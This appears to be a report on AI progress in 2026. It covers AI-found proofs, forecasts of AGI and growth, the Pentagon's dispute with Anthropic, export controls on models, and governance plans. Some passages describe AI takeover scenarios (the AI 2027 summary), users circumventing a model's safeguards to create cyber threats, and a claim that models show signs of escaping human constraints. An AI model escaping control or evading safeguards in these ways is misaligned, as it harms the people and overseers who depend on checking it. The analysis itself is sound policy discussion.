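Mathematics moved much faster in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver has to make each of n statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Each condition involves at most three of the statements. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the exponent was still a fixed number times n. The hypothesis held that no method could make the exponent grow more slowly than n, and OpenAI's AI found one that does.

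OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, so researchers didn't need to trust OpenAI or run a trial. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how they posted simpler versions within days. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about how evenly the prime numbers are spread that had been open since 1859. This immediately established the many theorems that mathematicians had already derived by assuming the hypothesis was true.

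Either result would have been among the greatest in its field even if it had taken a person a lifetime. Neither immediately changes anything outside mathematics, however. An exponent of n/log₂n, for example, would be enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but with 1,000 statements it still means about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or tens of thousands of years on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. A theorem also adds nothing to GDP until someone makes something with it. (Even in mathematics some institutions are slow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1m for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, waits at least two years after publication before it pays.)

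The proofs and rentosertib differ mostly in how quickly they can be checked. A computer can check a step in a proof within minutes, so an AI can try millions of ideas and keep the ones that work, while a drug company has to give its molecule to patients and wait. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions and real-world testing will determine the pace of progress in medicine, whatever happens in the labs. It also supports the expectation of a research feedback loop, because much of AI research, such as making a training program run faster, can be checked almost as quickly as a proof.

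Fast results are hard for a lab to keep to itself. Anthropic's Claude had found its own way to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days before OpenAI published, so neither lab was far ahead, and anyone can now use the method for free. Weaknesses in cryptography are an exception, since a lab can keep them secret. A successful drug takes a decade to develop, but its owner can patent it and charge for it for years. If AI transforms medicine, much of the profit may therefore go to companies like Insilico that took their molecules through the trials. The frontier labs will share in it only if they do the same.

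## What experts and company leaders forecast

Whether the labs become central depends mostly on AI they haven't built yet. Statistics and experiments only cover AI that already exists, so answering the question requires forecasts, many of which come from people who gain if others believe them. Forecasts that seem to contradict each other may also be about different things. For example, "AGI by 2029" and "growth of 2.5% in 2030" could both turn out to be right.

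### Hassabis's dates for AGI

| When Hassabis spoke | What he expected | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 50% chance within five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

In sixteen months, the middle of Hassabis's range moved from about the end of 2032 to early 2029. The 2025 estimate comes from Wilkins (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, and those from 2026 come from 澎湃新闻. His estimates may have shortened less steadily than the table suggests, because Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, notes that some outlets quoted longer ones from early 2026. Only the 2025 estimate came with a probability, so we can't tell whether he considers "two to three years" about 50% likely or very likely.

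He seems to have shortened his timetable without choosing an easier target. He still defines AGI as a system with every cognitive ability people have. He has proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 has to work out general relativity by itself. The proofs of autumn 2026 don't meet that standard, because people had already posed the problems. Others use a much lower standard. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, joked that the AGI next door had arrived the month before.

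Hassabis needs to impress investors less than his rivals do, although his drug company was reportedly seeking money that same month. In 2011 his co-founder Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he gave the same odds in 2023. He had no product to sell in 2011, but he had a start-up built on the idea of human-level AI.

### Checking Altman and Amodei

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have made several forecasts that are specific enough to check.

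| Speaker and date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Agents came, but little measurable change in output |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years | Due between January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code for September 2026 |
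| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years | Due by May 2030, with no sign of it yet |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can find "novel insights", probably in 2026 | Correct |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI announced one on time |

Altman and Amodei have done better at predicting what AI can do than how it will affect companies and jobs. Altman's forecast of novel insights was bold in 2025, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis the following year. The research intern forecast is less impressive, because OpenAI set the goal and judged whether it had met it. Amodei's forecast about code came true about a year late, even counting only his own company.

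His unemployment forecast is much further from what outside experts expect. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median member of an expert panel predicted that white-collar employment would grow 2% by 2030.

Both men have a motive to exaggerate, because a short timeline makes a high share price look reasonable. But they probably believe what they say. People who think AGI is close are more likely to found a company to build it, so lab founders would have shorter timelines than other experts even without a financial motive.

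### What the economists signed

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reproduces the text, which has only three points. The signatories agreed that:

- AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".
- This "could" transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. Many people might lose their jobs, but living standards might also rise a great deal.
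- Policymakers, economists and the heads of technology firms "must act now". They should study how transformative AI would affect the economy, and create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

The statement includes no date for AGI, growth rate or probability, so someone who puts the chance of a transformation at 5% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. That helps explain why Acemoglu signed, even though his model predicts a barely noticeable effect of AI on productivity. He argued that the labs' pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, and he wants to redirect it. The statement is good evidence that many leading economists take a transformation seriously, but not that they expect one. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers, described economists as "driving in the fog" in Stanford Digital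 Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Some signatories have a stake in the subject. Silicon Canals lists OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who signed as individuals and not for their companies. The economist John Cochrane rejected the call for action. He accepted that AI might have big effects, but objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to do the same with the steam engine.

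### Growth forecasts

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

Participants forecast annual growth in US GDP, averaged over five years. They also forecast it assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The table shows the median answers, with the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast in brackets.

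| Group | Growth expected, 2025–29 | Growth expected, 2045–49 | Growth if AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, the typical economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s. Multiplying the two gives a 1.4% chance of such growth, and the slower scenarios add a little. Hassabis's comparison with the industrial revolution requires growth of about 7% starting now.

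The economists expected AI to improve a lot, but expected slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages to hold growth back. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

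The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, so the sample may be unusual. Its forecasts of AI progress also already look too slow. Economists gave a 39% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. On METR's tasks, which are tidier than freelance jobs, models had passed that level by November 2026.

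Economists disagree about whether AI will have a net effect on jobs, and in which direction. In a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

### When experts expect AGI

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes computer scientists, economists and AI company staff. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the system must cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

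The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8, to allow for AGI not arriving, gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, almost thirty years after Hassabis's even-odds date.

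However, the same experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040. They seem to think a transformation could well come before AGI, which Karnofsky's definition allows. Their average rating of AI's likely importance had risen in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

Small changes in a question's wording can move such dates by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047. The date for a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every *occupation* was 2116. In a survey a year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060.

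### The mechanism of AI 2027

Most surveys cover how much AI will change the world but not who will control it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers both in a month-by-month scenario. In this scenario, a fictional American lab called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI is better at programming than any person, and running 200,000 copies makes the lab's algorithms improve four times as fast. The main bottleneck is then choosing good experiments, until a later AI surpasses the best human researchers at that too. By September the lab makes about a year's progress every week, and superintelligence follows within months.

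OpenBrain keeps its best models for itself, so a lead of a few months over its rivals becomes decisive, and the US government gets closely involved. In one ending, the lab and the government keep racing and the AI wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down, and a small group of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later because they thought it could also take much longer. Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised that figure to 75%. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a lab would choose to keep over its human programmers was late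 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect an AI researcher better than any human in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

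METR's study of Anthropic prompted the change. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score since October 2025, up from about 15, a 1.9-fold increase. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the earlier pace, so progress would be roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

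This is a big revision to base on one company's partly secret data. METR's estimates of the new speed ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how hard it assumed the benchmarks were. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be under a tenth, and Anthropic would probably be behind the scenario. Kokotajlo has no obvious financial motive for alarm, since he left OpenAI in 2024 prepared to give up his shares so that he could criticise it, but he has staked his reputation on a scenario named for 2027.

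### The interest-rate test

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so bond prices might be more honest than surveys. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates would be much higher if markets expected either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save today, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. A simplified version of the theory is

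r = ρ + θg + p

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, g at 1.5% and p at zero, r is 2.5%, about what 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid in 2025. If g were 7%, r would be 8%.

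The test is better at detecting confidence than worry among investors. If they saw a 50% chance that rates would be 8% for the next 30 years, and otherwise expected 2.5%, a 30-year bond would yield about 4.2%. If they saw only a 10% chance, it would yield about 2.8%, and government deficits or borrowing for data centres could easily produce the same rise of 0.3 percentage points above 2.5%.

Another objection is that g must be the growth savers expect for *themselves*. If they expect to lose their jobs while AI's gains go to the owners of chips, they will save more, and rates will fall. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term yields tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have feared for their incomes, or each new model may have made extreme outcomes seem less likely to them.

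Investors may also be badly informed, since bond traders can't see the unreleased models that METR saw. Those who expect extinction have little reason to bet on it, because they wouldn't live to spend the winnings. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that bond investors in 2025 didn't expect the decade Hassabis forecast, but they are weak evidence that it won't happen.

### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

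Outside experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030. Their median forecast was 20%, and it happened about 14 months after the survey.

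That miss alone would prove little, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. But LEAP's members also underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow. In spring 2026, their median forecast for the longest task AI could do with 80% reliability by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but its forecasts for the period since have been closer than those of most experts. Forecasts about work have been less accurate. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, a radiologist still reads every scan in the best trial of AI in breast screening.

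This record suggests giving more weight to insiders' dates for new capabilities, perhaps with a year or so added, than to the expert panel's, and giving little weight to insiders' forecasts for jobs. Economists' growth forecasts have been more accurate so far, but mostly because growth has stayed normal, which is easy to predict. They have never had to forecast an economy in which AI does most of the research at a leading lab.

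## How governments have treated the leading labs

Government decisions about the leading labs are useful evidence of how much the labs matter, because a government has to deal with the consequences of banning a supplier or shutting off a product. Officials also know things that most forecasters don't, because the labs brief them on unreleased models. If officials saw OpenAI or Anthropic as ordinary software suppliers, they would haggle over terms and buy elsewhere when talks failed. They would try to control a lab they thought held strategic power, or at least keep its products away from their enemies. In 2026 the US government acted in both ways, mostly toward Anthropic.

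### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed, most of which is undisputed. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to work on top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic let military users do things it forbids to most customers, such as offensive cyber operations. It kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see or block what the military asked Claude.

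In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

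A raid in Venezuela made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had told Palantir, a defence contractor, it had concerns about Claude's role in the capture of President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to the use. But Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

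On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5pm on the 27th to accept. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

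Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred any company that does business with the military from dealing with Anthropic at all. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic hostile. The next morning, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to agreeing a new contract.

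The original agreement was worth at most $100m a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. The wider ban threatened several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue, because many of its customers also work for the Pentagon.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. The older law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might use that supplier to sabotage military systems. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by setting out to punish the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into copies of Claude already running on military systems. Lin set the designation aside but noted that the Pentagon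 was free to buy AI elsewhere. An appeal was likely, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other law dates from 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's use of this law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that motive doesn't matter under the law. Even without a hidden off switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The majority also held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about sabotage and deception, which have little in common with a supplier openly enforcing its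 terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). In the meantime, MeriTalk reports, Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors can still use it for other customers,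 as can other federal agencies for their own work.

How much this dispute reveals about AI depends on why Hegseth went so far. If Lin is right that Hegseth was punishing a critic, it reveals little, because governments punish newspapers and universities for criticism too. Thayer (2026), who defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a supplier of AI for critical missions creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That concern is more specific to AI, since an army would probably not have it about a supplier of spreadsheet software.

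But Hegseth also told Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers, and OpenAI, Google and xAI did sign. No lab can dictate terms to a large customer as long as several offer similar models, and Anthropic's limits kept only its own model out of these uses.

The government had more trouble replacing Claude than Trump had suggested it would. In April, less than two months after he wrote that "we don't need it", Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model, and news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Because the administration had a strong political reason to avoid Anthropic, its interest in Mythos is better evidence of strategic value than anything Hegseth said.

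### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence for two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials were reacting to reports that users could get round the safeguards on Fable 5, which was on general sale, and create cyber threats. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Of Anthropic's models, the letter covered only these two, and it restricted their use only by foreigners, wherever they were, including those living in the United States without permanent residence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that even Anthropic's foreign employees would have needed a licence. To be sure of complying, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers.

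The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Customers also receive only the model's answers, not the model itself, and American regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best argument is probably that a rival could distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the export rules don't count potential access to a technology as a release of it.

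The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reports. The US government had also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

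Officials evidently thought these models were too dangerous to treat like ordinary software. The episode also shows how little power a lab has against its own government, even when it owns a strategic asset. One letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market worldwide within hours, whereas the British state needed generations to rein in the East India Company.

### Review before release

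At about the same time, the government set up a voluntary scheme to examine powerful models before their public release. The scheme is expressly not "preclearance", the official permission that companies need before they can sell certain products, such as drugs. A lab can skip the review or release a model without waiting for approval, and it gets no safety certificate for taking part. Bills before Congress would make some checks compulsory. In the European Union, the Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

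OpenAI used the scheme for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the government had asked for no changes. OpenAI had rated Astra's cybersecurity risk "critical" but blocked its most advanced hacking abilities before release, which may be why the reviewers asked for nothing more. But this account of the review comes from OpenAI, which benefits if customers take the review for official approval.

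The government's formal rules are less strict for a model that can break into computer networks than for a new headache pill. But the labs have good reason to cooperate voluntarily, because they have seen what the Commerce Department can do in 90 minutes. This informal pressure suggests that officials take the danger seriously but haven't decided what kind of company they are dealing with.

### The cryptography disclosure

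On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

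Three days before the announcement, the NSA had already acted on the discovery by urging the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans and confirmed that it was new and valid.

Technology companies don't always put their government first. Intel told some customers, including Chinese ones, about serious flaws in its processors but not US officials, who learned of them when the news broke in January 2018. Anthropic and OpenAI behaved more like partners of the security services. They also knew something about the nation's defences that its codebreakers apparently didn't. This gave them a kind of power, but probably not for long, because if two labs found weaknesses independently, a third could too.

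### A warning from Beijing

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

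The essay shows that the Party now allows, and perhaps wants, its officials to take the most extreme forecasts seriously. It is weaker evidence than an export ban, because publishing an essay requires almost no sacrifice. China also has a diplomatic reason to sound alarmed, since the most advanced models are American and any global agreement to slow down would give Chinese labs time to catch up. Its treatment of its own researchers may be more revealing, because it resembles how states treat weapons scientists. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets.

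### Arms makers, telecoms firms and chip makers

Almost everything the US government did to the labs in 2026 has a precedent. Governments have long given special treatment to companies that matter for defence, and few of those companies transformed society.

| Treatment of AI labs in 2026 | Earlier case |
|---|---|
| Hegseth barred Anthropic from military systems and tried to bar its business partners | In 2018 Congress stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms firm, or hiring contractors that used it |
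| He threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military | In 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors build ventilators |
| Commerce demanded export licences by letter | In 2022 it did the same for Nvidia's best AI chips |
| Commerce restricted software already on public sale | In the 1990s strong encryption counted as a munition, so Netscape offered foreigners a weaker web browser |
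| The government reviewed models that labs volunteered | In the 1980s the NSA reviewed cryptography papers that researchers chose to submit before publication |
| Labs withheld code-breaking methods | In the 1970s IBM discovered a powerful method and kept it secret after talks with the NSA |

Anthropic's refusal to allow some lawful uses also has precedents. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to stop American states from using them in executions. SpaceX limited how Ukraine's army could use its Starlink satellite service to control drones. Both companies remained ordinary in the sense used here, as did IBM.

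The precedents therefore greatly weaken the argument that AI will be transformative because governments treat the labs specially. Three of the four American episodes were also mainly about hacking and codes. Governments would restrict, review and worry about an excellent hacking tool even if it never raised economic growth by a tenth of a percentage point. Their conduct is good evidence that frontier models have become strategically important, but it adds little to the case that AI will change the world as much as industrialisation did.

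Commerce broke new ground by treating access to a model as an export, a step Mayer Brown calls unprecedented, but the novelty is more legal than technological. The D.C. Circuit's judges raised a more important difference when they questioned the lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box", while her colleague Gregory Katsas worried that it remained unpredictable. Engineers can check a missile against its design, but the Pentagon can test each new Claude model in only a sample of situations before using it. How the model behaves in the rest depends on training that Anthropic carried out.

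No arms maker or telecoms firm has supplied a product whose judgment the buyer has to trust in this way. Other labs' models pose the same problem, since the government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the Pentagon could probably exclude any lab that trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this creates uncertainty for contractors.

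Governments depend only modestly on the labs while people make the important decisions and models help with the paperwork. If ministries and armies leave more decisions to AI, whoever trains it will gain an influence over the state that Lockheed Martin never had. A government that foresaw this could train its own models or take over a lab. Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation among the risks to shareholders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nationalising a lab would be the clearest sign yet that a state considered AI transformative.

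## Governance and safety plans under each answer

If the labs are ordinary companies, governments have no reason to nationalise them. Courts can compensate people their products harm, competition authorities can stop one supplier from shutting out the others, and medical or financial regulators can decide which jobs a machine may do. Most of these institutions respond to harm after it happens, which would be too late if a lab were about to control something that every army and industry needed. People who expect a lab to gain that control want someone to check a model before the lab uses it.

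### Plans for an ordinary industry

Product liability law makes the seller of a faulty product pay for the damage it causes. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to decide which precautions they should take. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10bn of damage, the developer's expected liability is $100m, so it saves money if it can remove the risk for less than that.

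This works badly for the largest harms. A 1% chance of $10tn of damage has an expected cost of $100bn. But Anthropic's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, about $1.5tn, so they would count the risk as only $15bn.

Competition policy would try to keep several suppliers in business. A competition authority would therefore scrutinise Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and their contracts to supply it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open-weight models and several regulators instead of one, partly for security reasons. If thousands of products run on the same model, a flaw in that model affects them all, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

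In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would have regulators assess the risk of each task, because risk varies more within a field such as insurance than between fields. Software that refuses a claim needs much closer supervision than software that reads a scanned form. Clear rules can also speed up adoption. When the American aviation regulator set rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

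Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an attack or accident, wherever it starts. In a later essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose that governments pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. Governments would also screen orders for synthetic biological material and track dangerous substances, which would hinder even terrorists who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

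### The case against drastic controls

Narayanan and Kapoor call the opposite approach nonproliferation. It tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They doubt it can work for long, since the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread and training one keeps getting cheaper. Governments would need ever more intrusive controls to get the same effect. The few licensed companies would also face less competition, and only their own researchers could study the best models closely. If one of those models leaked, a country that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

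They also define an "extraordinary" government intervention, which needs a stronger justification, as one that prevents harm that hasn't yet happened, restricts people who wouldn't themselves cause it, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable and Mythos did all three. It was meant to prevent future attacks, restricted Anthropic instead of hackers, and took effect without a vote or a public consultation.

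Politicians have overreached in this way before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed outlawing bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

This case is persuasive as long as rivals stay close behind the leading lab. But by the research equation, a four-month lead could grow from a twofold to a twentyfold advantage if research accelerated. Power would then concentrate without government help, and the open-weight models that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would be too weak to balance it. Resilience also does little about a model that causes harm from inside a lab, except protect its targets. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have invested very little in resilience. It is harder to arrange than restrictions on one company, which a president can impose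 with a letter, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies.

### Plans for labs at the centre

If the research feedback loop is the main danger, the most important period for inspection comes before a model's release. Plans for this case therefore put inspectors inside the company to test models before staff use them.

Such plans also need much better security. A lab that spends six months making its model safe gains little if a foreign intelligence service copies the model in the first week and runs it without the safeguards. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described five levels of protection for a model's trained parameters, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. A drawback of better security is that it helps the leading lab keep its advantage for longer.

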